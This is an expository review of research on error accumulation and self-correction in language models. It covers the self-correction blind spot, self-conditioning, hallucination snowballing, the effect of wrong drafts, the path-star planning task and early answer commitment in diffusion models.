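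Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2, an early language model. They had it continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia up to a length of 512 tokens, and used a copy of it fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert. The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. Compared with a model whose errors never accumulate, GPT-2 made 61% more errors when it always chose the most probable token, and 39% more when it sampled at random.

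Differences in how the studies chose tokens probably explain part of their disagreement. He and colleagues mostly used sampling, while a model that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) tends to fall into loops. In Arora and colleagues' tests, the share of repeated four-token sequences was 0.90 with greedy decoding and 0.19 with sampling. Arora and colleagues also generated texts several times longer, so slow drift had more time to appear.

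Recent work on distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher's output, also reports growing gaps. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) added up the differences between the teacher's and student's predictions over a response, once with reference text as the context and once with the student's own text. The gap between the two totals widened with length. It would widen even if the extra error per token stayed constant, so the result shows that the student does worse on its own text, but not that the extra error per token increases with length.

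*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after its teacher's reasoning. The predictions diverged more as the text got longer. But different texts call for different next words, and longer texts have more room to differ, so even a flawless student would show some divergence. This measurement therefore can't separate harmless variation from error.

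A cleaner test keeps the reasoning correct and changes only its appearance. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) took correct traces from several reasoning models, altered one step at a fixed point and had the same model continue from there. Some changes in style alone impaired the model's recovery, as errors did. A restyled step gives the model no false information, so the harm must come from its unfamiliar form, as exposure bias would predict.

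### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to detect it, or may be able to detect it but fail to act. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continues. When the user asked for 1 + 1 and included "The answer is 3" in the message, one model objected and explained why the answer is 2. When its own response began with the same sentence, the model stopped after that sentence.

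If $P_{\text{own}}$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own response, and $P_{\text{user}}$ the share after the same error from the user, then the self-correction blind spot is

$$B = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own response instead of the user's message. It is 0 if the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 if the model never corrects the error in its own response. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer to grade-school math problems 65.2% of the time when the user supplied the error and 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own response, so its blind spot was $1 - 0.019/0.652$, or 97%.

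Tsui tested 14 open-weight models, none in a reasoning mode, on three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial slips such as the sum above, the second has 1,313 grade-school math solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and the third has 448 harder solutions with errors that language models actually made. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

| Kind of error | Right answer, error from the user | Right answer, error in the model's response |
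|---|---|---|
| Trivial slips | 91% | 50% |
| Inserted mistakes in grade-school math | 88% | 18% |
| Real mistakes in harder math | 62% | 20% |

The effect extended beyond small models and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and on keeping track of shuffled objects.

The comparison changes both who appears to have made the error and whether a reply is expected. A user's message calls for a reply, but the model can stop after a finished answer in its own response, as it did after "The answer is 3". Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two changes, because the marker that identifies the speaker also starts a new turn. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a habit of stopping after an answer, which matters less in the middle of a reasoning trace,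 where the model still has text to write.

### Adding the missing corrections

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data used for fine-tuning. Words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" often introduce a correction, so Tsui counted them in several public collections. In five collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the typical example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning traces are much longer, which explains part of the difference, but a model trained only on the ordinary collections gets very few examples of responses that change direction.

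*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that fine-tuning treats each demonstration as the work of an expert, so the right continuation always assumes that "all preceding steps are correct". A model that learns this pattern will build on whatever it has written. Text that begins with a mistake and then repairs it would break the pattern.

To test the idea, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% across the three sets of errors. Correction improved on math problems even though more than 98% of the traces came from other subjects, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting errors. Tsui credits the corrections with much of the effect, though the worked solutions in the data also rule out wrong options one by one, which is a mild form of correction.

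The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because the blind spot depends on the ratio of two accuracies and both changed. On the grade-school problems, accuracy after an error in the model's own response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy after an error from the user fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller. If it had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%, so most of the improvement is still real.

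Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's response helped even more, without any training. In Tsui's tests, it reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average. On the grade-school problems, it raised the share of right answers from 18% to 80%, while "But" and "However" raised it to only about 60%. With "Wait", the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2% over the three sets, almost the same as the 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it.

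The ability to correct these errors was therefore already present, but ordinary fine-tuning had left it unused. The test cannot show whether adding "Wait" is a good policy in general, because every item contains an error and reopening the question can only help. In ordinary use, the model would also reopen correct answers.

Tsui then looked for the cause inside two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. He recorded the internal activations at the last token of the error in both versions of each problem and averaged the difference between the versions. Subtracting this average while the model processed an error in its own response pushed the activations toward their state when a user makes the error. A moderate push raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random push of the same size left it at 1.9%. Subtracting the difference measured on one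 set of problems also improved correction on others.

So the model's representation of the speaker's role affects whether a correction follows. But the push closed only about two-fifths of the gap in that case, and a stronger push sometimes made the results worse. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations along this direction, so it must work in another way. Tsui suggests that the model learned during pretraining that such words come before rechecking.

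### Exposure bias or missing corrections?

In a broad sense, all of this is exposure bias, because models see few responses with errors in fine-tuning and many in actual use. But the fine-tuning experiment points to a narrower fault, which is that the training data lacked a particular kind of example. Tsui trained the student with ordinary next-token prediction on 5,306 finished traces from another model. The student never practiced on its own output, so the mismatch that defines exposure bias remained, yet three-quarters of the blind spot disappeared.

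Other details favor the narrower account. An error in 1 + 1 leaves no time for drift to build up. The errors came from outside the tested model, so a bias specific to its own writing could not have produced the effect. Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning mode, using the same parameters. Averaged over the three sets of errors, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after an error placed in its own response 11.7% of the time with the mode off and 84.3% with it on. A model that learned to correct itself in one format can evidently fail to do so in another.

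Exposure bias in the stricter sense better explains why a change of style alone does harm, and why GPT-2 drifts into repetition. It is also a plausible cause of accumulating error in small models trained to imitate strong ones, for which the favorable theorem may not hold. If exposure bias is the cause, the remedy would be practice on the model's own text, which reinforcement learning provides. If the cause is a lack of corrections in the training text, the remedy would be demonstrations that include backtracking.

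Neither account explains most of the errors that models make on their own. Tsui also collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had left uncorrected in their own answers, and showed each model its own errors as if they came from a user. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share that a model could have caught, since failing to correct an error once doesn't prove inability. Even so, the average blind spot of 64.5% applies to planted errors, many of them easy to see. The errors left in a model's own answers are ones it has already failed to correct, and the gap in knowledge that caused an error often keeps the model from recognizing it.

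A lack of corrections is even less likely to explain the failures of reasoning models, because their training data is full of corrections. Tsui found that these models' blind spot is generally small and sometimes slightly negative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B still had a 49% blind spot on the trivial slips. But on the real mistakes in harder math, it failed about half the time wherever the error appeared, reaching the right answer 49.1% of the time when the user supplied the error and 48.9% when the error was in its own response.

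## Why does a model keep agreeing with what it has already written?

A model may also keep a wrong answer because of self-conditioning, in which what it has already written influences what it writes next. One explanation is that to predict the next word well, a model has to infer what sort of text it is continuing, and it treats its own words as evidence, just as it would another writer's.

### How four sentences can settle a choice

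Suppose a problem suggests two approaches, only one of which works, and the model starts by giving each an even chance. It happens to write a sentence that belongs to the first approach. Such a sentence is three times as likely in a solution that uses the first approach as in one that uses the second. By Bayes' rule, each sentence of this kind multiplies the odds by three, so after $n$ of them the probability of the first approach is

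$$P = \frac{3^n}{3^n + 1}$$

| Sentences written | Probability of the first approach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 1 | 3/4 (75%) |
| 2 | 9/10 (90%) |
| 3 | 27/28 (96%) |
| 4 | 81/82 (99%) |

After writing four sentences that follow the first approach, the model assigns a high probability to a fifth that does the same, even though it has gained no new information about the problem. It sampled the first sentence by chance. If it had sampled one that followed the second approach, it would now assign an equally high probability to continuing with that approach.

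81/82 is a reasonable probability that the text is a solution by the first approach, because four sentences in a row suggest one. The probability that the approach works should still be 1/2. Training on finished solutions encourages a model to confuse these two probabilities, because the people who wrote the solutions usually knew beforehand which approach worked. In the sock problem, 3/5 × 3/5 would be the right product if the first sock went back in the drawer, and a competent author writes it only for that version. Once a model has written it, the trace resembles solutions to that version, which end in 9/25.

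A genuine check brings new information, but that information has to outweigh everything before it. Suppose the check's result is ten times more likely if the second approach is right. If the odds were even before the check, the probability that the first approach is right would fall to 1/11, or 9%. If they were 81 to 1 in favor of the first approach, they would fall only to 8.1 to 1, or 89%. An error in the check then looks more likely than an error in the approach, which is how the model comes to dismiss the figure of 3/10 in the sock trace.

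### Delusions in sequence models

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call such false inferences delusions. Their simplest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in the box it picked.

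Let $\theta$ be the box that holds the prize and $a$ the box chosen. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks a choice that the model made itself, without knowing $\theta$. Such a choice carries no information about where the prize is, but the model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

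Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five levers, in which the best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 pulls, a model that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever twice, once pulling the same one 19 times. When the model learned only from the payouts, all three runs ended mostly on the best lever. Three runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show that a model can keep repeating a bad choice despite poor results.

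The effect is small when outside information already settles the hidden fact and large when that information is ambiguous, which limits how far the argument applies to reasoning. The boxes and levers respond to the model's choices, while a trace usually contains only the question and the model's own words. A model that matched its training text perfectly would also copy the writers' correct choices, so the delusion would not arise. The account therefore fits a trace only when the model cannot yet tell from the question which approach it needs.

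Like DAgger, the proposed remedy has an expert label the situations that the model reaches by itself, but it is meant to correct delusions caused by hidden information. DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas these delusions, according to Ortega and colleagues, remain however large the model is and however many recordings it learns from.

This account only partly explains drifting beliefs. A model that gives one of two approaches a 60% chance, and samples in proportion to its probabilities, would commit to that approach in 60% of traces and to the other in 40%. Its average belief would stay at 60%, which implies a Martingale Score of zero, but He et al. mostly found positive scores. Decoding may explain part of the difference, because many models run with settings that favor their most probable words, which tips each choice toward whichever approach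 is ahead.

### The Hypothesis Lock-In Model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a formal model of the same tendency. It has three stages. The language model draws an initial hypothesis $h_0$ from the question $q$. It then writes each reasoning token $R_t$ from

$$P(R_t \mid q, h_0, R_1, \dots, R_{t-1})$$

and finally it gives an answer and a confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath argue that tokens which agree with $h_0$ accumulate, so confidence rises with length. Whether the answer is correct depends only on $h_0$, which never changes.

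Hiremath and Hiremath's model therefore assumes the lock-in it is meant to explain. A text can propose an idea and then refute it, so conditioning on an early hypothesis does not by itself stop a writer from dropping it. To get lock-in, they have to assume separately that contradicting tokens are improbable, and they give no independent reason why. In the example of the two approaches, commitment instead follows from the three-to-one ratio, and enough contrary evidence would reverse it.

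The model predicts that calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, first falls as reasoning gets longer and then rises. Hiremath and Hiremath tested this on 47 trick questions, asking Llama-3.1-8B for four amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 0.050 |
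| Heavy | 74% | 0.015 |

The error rose and then fell, almost the reverse of the predicted curve, and was lowest with the most reasoning. Accuracy improved by 28 percentage points, which could not happen if the first hypothesis decided the answer. Overconfidence, the amount by which average confidence exceeded accuracy, also fell from 0.49 with no reasoning to 0.25 with heavy reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the curve does not match the prediction and that real models can revise their first hypothesis.

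The study's data could not have settled the matter anyway. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and a model that hedges is probably less likely to give a usable answer. The reported figures also conflict. Under the paper's definition, calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, but in the condition with no reasoning, the error is 0.044 and the gap is 0.49.

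### False claims in support of a false answer

Better evidence came in 2023, when chatbots usually answered first and explained afterwards. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT began 98% of its responses with yes or no, but its average accuracy was only 40%. For GPT-4, the figures were 96% and 17%.

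The models justified every wrong answer. GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. The researchers opened a new conversation and asked the same model about the false claim alone. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 87%, including the one about 9677. The researchers call this snowballing, because one error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

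This fits the inference account well. In ordinary writing, a factorization usually follows the statement that a number is not prime, so a model that has just written "No" is likely to produce one. However, the recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because every claim in the second conversation was false and a model with a general tendency to answer "No" would have scored well.

Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. They answered all the senator questions correctly, and the error rate fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. A model that reasons first commits to an answer only after doing some work, but a false step in that reasoning can then have the same effect as a wrong first word.

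### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured self-conditioning on a task that needs no planning. The prompt gives each word in a set of common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word and adds its number to a running sum. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous sum properly, even if that sum was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

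In smaller models, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, which shows that a long context alone reduces accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no such loss. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models, so greater size largely solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues link this to a model's ability to continue in the same manner as several worked examples in its prompt, which is useful if the examples are right. But a history full of wrong sums looks like the work of someone who adds badly, so its most likely continuation includes more wrong sums. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from context, so there is little reason to expect them to be less prone to this problem.

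Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect either. But Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The chat format also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn, and its reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but in a related test, keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped a model without thinking mode, which favors the second.

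### Do errors chain more in larger models?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for chained errors in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose steadily with model size, to 1.71 in the largest model.

The ratio rises partly because its baseline, the chance that an unsupported claim follows a supported one, falls from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying the baseline by the ratio gives the chance that an unsupported claim follows another unsupported one, which falls from about 80% to 50%. Larger models therefore make fewer unsupported claims in both cases, but making one raises their chance of making another by more than it does in smaller models. These figures do not support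 the suggestion in the paper's title that larger models are less reliable overall.

The ratio also does not prove that one false claim causes the next. Neighboring claims are often about the same obscure subject, so both may be false because both are hard to get right. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This excludes subjects the model knew nothing about, but some claims within an answer can still be harder than others.

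An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. Chakrabarti compared each model's word probabilities with those of a stronger model and suppressed words where the disagreement between the two was far from average. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of second false claims across six models from three families. What a model writes just after an error evidently affects whether it makes another. But the first false claim remained in the text, so the experiment does not measure how much of the harm that claim caused.

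### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Hard reasoning differs from long factual answers and running sums because the model has to find an approach for itself. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They placed one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and told the model to check each step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. The wrong solutions were real attempts by strong open models, sometimes including the tested model, with the thinking removed. The researchers kept only problems that those models solved on some attempts but not others.

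Wrong drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10–20 percentage points compared with no draft, and some models lost far more. On the 2024 AIME problems, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. The strongest proprietary models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the 2024 problems and from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 problems. The mathematics sets had only 10 to 21 problems each, so the individual figures are rough. But the drop also appeared on 132 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-32B fell from 57.6% to 34.2%.

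Because drafts are often right, a model can reasonably rely on them and lose some accuracy when one is wrong, but having drafts should not lower its average accuracy. A correct draft raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems to 73.1%. But if the drafts had been correct 51.9% of the time, as often as the model's unaided answers, its average accuracy would have been about 46%, lower than if it had ignored them.

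Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to see how the drafts influenced the models. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches join. The distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. For example, (6 + 4) × 2 + 2 and (6 + 4) × 2 − 2 are one change apart, because only the last operation differs. The models' answers were closer to a wrong draft's tree when they had been given the draft than when they had not. This was still true when the researchers removed the sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas.

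If a draft does harm only because the model assumes it is correct, telling the model that the draft is wrong should remove the harm. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that labeled the draft incorrect several times. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
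| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The label helped two of these models, but all four were still less accurate than they were without a draft. On MMLU-Redux, which is multiple-choice, five of six models did better with a labeled wrong draft than with none, probably because it ruled out an option. So the whole explanation can't be that models treat the draft as evidence of the right answer. A draft also seems to make its steps easier to write again, even when the model has reason to reject the draft's conclusion.

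Cheng and colleagues found the same when they selected responses in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still reached only 28.5% on the 2024 AIME problems. The Nemotron models, however, recovered fully on the mathematics sets and even exceeded their accuracy without a draft. This selection favors responses that were going well, so it probably overstates the recovery. GPT-OSS-20B did poorly despite that bias, so recognizing the error was clearly not enough for it.

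### Why the two tests disagree about reasoning models

Sinha and colleagues found thinking models unaffected by earlier errors, while Cheng and colleagues found them badly affected. Both teams tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode and deleted earlier thinking, so neither the choice of models alone nor the deletion can explain the difference.

The errors themselves were very different. In the running sum, each earlier error is a single number, and each turn requires a new, small step. A wrong sum at turn 60 contains no method that could mislead the model at turn 100. In *Contextual Drag*, the error is an entire argument about the question the model now has to answer, with a method, intermediate results and a conclusion, any of which the model can adopt.

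Another difference is that Sinha and colleagues' models ignored their earlier answers, whereas the prompts in Cheng and colleagues' tests told models to examine the draft. But that instruction explains little of the gap, because leaving it out did not restore accuracy. Difficulty probably matters more. A thinking model can easily add one number without help, but on a hard competition problem it may have no better idea than the one in the draft.

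*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied a case between the two, in which a user repeats a question after the model has answered it wrongly. A wrong answer in the context lowered the performance of strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Across the experiments, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The inference account predicts this growing harm, because a repeated answer adds no information.

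Premature commitment resembles the draft test more than the running sum, because the early error concerns the problem the model is still solving. Unlike both, it involves an error in the model's current thinking, which has not been deleted. The good result on running sums is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model will abandon a bad approach halfway through a trace.

### Training a model to start again

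If recognizing an error is not enough, a model might learn to set the flawed text aside and start over. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to do this with 80,000 examples. Half contained a wrong draft, followed by reasoning that found it incorrect and then a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. The researchers call this pattern fallback behavior. The other half contained a correct draft, which the model verified and reused.

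| Problem set | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before → after | Correct draft, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% |

HMMT is another American mathematics competition. The training improved accuracy with wrong drafts on all four sets, but the gain was large only on the 2024 AIME problems, and accuracy stayed below what the model had reached with no draft. Although half of the training examples had taught the model to reuse correct drafts, its accuracy with them fell by 22–28 points, which removed most of their benefit.

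This trade is worthwhile only if enough of the drafts are wrong. On the 2024 AIME problems, the gains outweigh the losses once about half of the drafts are wrong. The share must exceed about 81% on the two HMMT sets and 93% on the 2025 AIME problems. A model that usually gets its early steps right would lose more than it gained from such training.

Reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding only the final answer, raised accuracy after a wrong draft by just 1.9–5.0 points. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a reward does not specifically teach a model to start again. Nam and colleagues got a better result by inserting wrong answers into the training prompts and rewarding correct final answers. Models trained this way did 43–60% better in misleading contexts than models trained by ordinary RLVR, which suggests that rewarding final answers can teach a model to recover if its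 training includes enough errors.

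## Is predicting text from left to right itself at fault?

Critics of next-token prediction often combine two claims. One is that a model generating text in order has to choose an opening before it has written what follows. The other is that a model trained on finished text in order may never learn how to choose the opening. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, separate these claims because they call for different remedies. A program that checks the model's work and backs up could correct mistakes made during writing if the model has learned to choose well, but it can't recover an ability the model never learned.

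### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle to test the claim about training. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length leave one central node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. In this example the center is 12 and the goal is 26:

```
12 → 7  → 31 → 5
12 → 40 → 3  → 26   (goal)
12 → 18 → 9  → 22
```

The model's input lists only the separate links in shuffled order (3→26, 12→7, 9→22 and so on), followed by the start and the goal. The puzzle is easy to solve backward from the goal, because 3 leads to 26, 40 leads to 3, and 12 leads to 40. The three arms look alike from the start, so the model has to trace the path before it writes the first step.

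Next-token training turns the answer into separate predictions, each made with the correct earlier nodes in view.

| Nodes in view | Node to predict | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | Tracing the arm back from the goal |
| 12, 40 | 3 | Finding the link that starts at 40 |
| 12, 40, 3 | 26 | Finding the link that starts at 3 |

The model quickly learns to look up the next link, which handles every node but the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. At the first node the model can only guess, so with $d$ arms its chance of writing the whole path correctly is

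$$P(\text{correct path}) = \frac{1}{d} \times 1 \times \dots \times 1 = \frac{1}{d}$$

More training does not easily improve the guess, because the model now has to learn the whole backward search from predicting the first node alone. Suppose the search takes five lookups and the model could learn any of ten rules for each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations finds the right node, and a combination with four correct rules does no better than one with none. If the model had not already learned to predict the later nodes by the shortcut, it could have learned the lookups one at a time from predicting those nodes.

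Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments fit this account. They trained two transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data but chose the right arm on new graphs of the same shape only about one time in $d$. When they gave the models a random first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

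Two changes to the training helped. Models that learned to write the path backwards, from goal to start, solved the task. The other change replaced the correct earlier nodes with copies of an uninformative lookahead token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but it worked on some easier graphs. On those graphs, the model became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests that it had learned to work backwards.

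In this task, the model must answer without writing any working first, whereas a reasoning model could start by writing that 26 comes from 3 and 3 from 40. The result therefore applies to reasoning traces only where they open with a choice whose reasons are missing from the training text, such as which method to try.

### Is the shortcut to blame?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained models to predict only the first node, so there were no later nodes to predict with the shortcut. The models still failed in every trial. This shows that the easy predictions do not directly prevent models from learning the hard one. The result is still compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, in which models fail because they lose what they could have learned from predicting the later nodes, since training on only the first node also removes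 that opportunity.

The layout of the puzzle mattered a great deal. When Frydenlund kept the links of each arm together and put the goal before the graph, ordinary next-token training succeeded in every trial with two to five arms. When the links were shuffled, the usual language model, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, never learned the task. Frydenlund proved that such a model could nevertheless represent a solution. A model that could read the graph in both directions succeeded in up to 5 of 11 trials when the training data paired each graph with several goals. Frydenlund doubts that the failure extends to tasks that don't require rebuilding a graph from shuffled pieces.

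Later work supports a narrower version of the original explanation. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) used a tree-shaped puzzle in which the earlier nodes do not reveal the next one. Without that shortcut, models began to learn planning from next-token training, though they learned it better when trained to predict several future tokens at once. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that training on several future tokens made models worse at predicting the next one.

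*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the ordinary next-token loss but changed the training data, inserting a piece of the later path before the answer. Models could then find paths through longer graphs, in one case even when they had to generate the inserted piece themselves. Next-token training can therefore teach a plan if the plan appears in the text before the steps that carry it out.

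Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found a related fault in the fine-tuning of pretrained models. They trained two small models on branching problems, with worked solutions that ran either forward from a fork or backward from the target. The models soon solved nearly every problem when trained on backward solutions. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k for large $k$ rose and then fell, and the models became highly confident at the fork even when they took the wrong branch.

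The same team then trained a model on grade-school math, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. When each problem came with only one style, the model grew confident about which style to use for each problem, and pass@k for large $k$ fell sharply. When each problem came with both, it fell only slightly. The loss and the overall mix were the same, so the difference came from whether the model saw one style or both for each problem. A model that sees only the option someone took, without the reason for it, can become confident in its choices without learning which option is better.

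### Models that can write the ending first

If left-to-right writing makes models commit early, systems that write in another order should not. If those systems also commit early, left-to-right writing can't be a necessary cause. A difference would be less informative, because these systems also differ from ordinary reasoning models in size, data and training, and it couldn't be attributed to order alone. Experiments that change the order within a single model provide stronger evidence.

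Diffusion language models allow such experiments. They start with a row of blank positions, predict all of them at every step, and usually keep the most confident predictions. In the standard version, a filled position stays filled. During training, the model restores randomly hidden parts of a text, so it learns in no fixed order. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) tested this kind of training on pairs of invented codes. A model trained this way always recalled either code from the other, while a left-to-right model always recalled the second from the first but never the reverse.

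Flexible order helps when a model has to give its answer before its reasoning. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Out of Order* that this requirement cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, by up to 67% in relative terms, while the diffusion model LLaDA-8B lost at most 14%. LLaDA-8B tended to fill in harder answers later, at around step 203 of 256 for the hardest formulas in an artificial test and step 10 for simple sums. It still got all but one of the hardest formulas wrong. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from a left-to-right one, lost up to 46%, so a model's training history matters as well as how it generates text.

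Diffusion models may fix the answer before the reasoning, even when the answer comes last on the page. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA-8B 512 positions for each MATH-500 problem. In 73.9% of responses, the model fixed the answer before filling in half of the preceding reasoning. Making it fill positions near the leftmost blank raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. With 1,024 positions, the model wrote little reasoning after the answer, and the gain shrank to 0.4 points. *HiLo-RD* (2026) also links early answers to limited space, using 155 cases that a diffusion model got wrong with 512 positions and right with 1,024.

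Yeom and colleagues also tested whether fixing the answer early reduces accuracy. They reserved one position for a multiple-choice answer and kept it blank until about halfway through. In a comparison run, they instead delayed a reasoning token that the model would have fixed at about the same time. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying the reasoning token, by 2.5 points for LLaDA-8B and 13.9 for Dream-7B. This is direct evidence that committing too soon can cause errors. The effect may differ in size in ordinary use, because reserving a position makes the models answer much earlier than usual.

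Wrong answers often settle early too. In *LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026), the same wrong answer persisted through the second quarter of generation in 14.9–60.5% of responses, across two newer diffusion models and three sets of math problems. Final error rates ranged from 21% to 62%, so many of the errors were probably in place by the midpoint. Blanking out and refilling part of the suspect responses raised accuracy by 2.2–5.4 points.

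How early an answer appears also depends on the rule for filling positions. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined grade-school problems that LLaDA-8B eventually got right. Halfway through decoding, the correct answer was already the model's leading prediction in 24.2% of cases under the usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions first, and in 97.2% when the model chose positions at random. Part of the gap may arise because the random version could work on the whole response at once, while the confidence version worked in blocks of 32 positions. Since the figures cover only problems the model got right, they measure early success rather than premature commitment.

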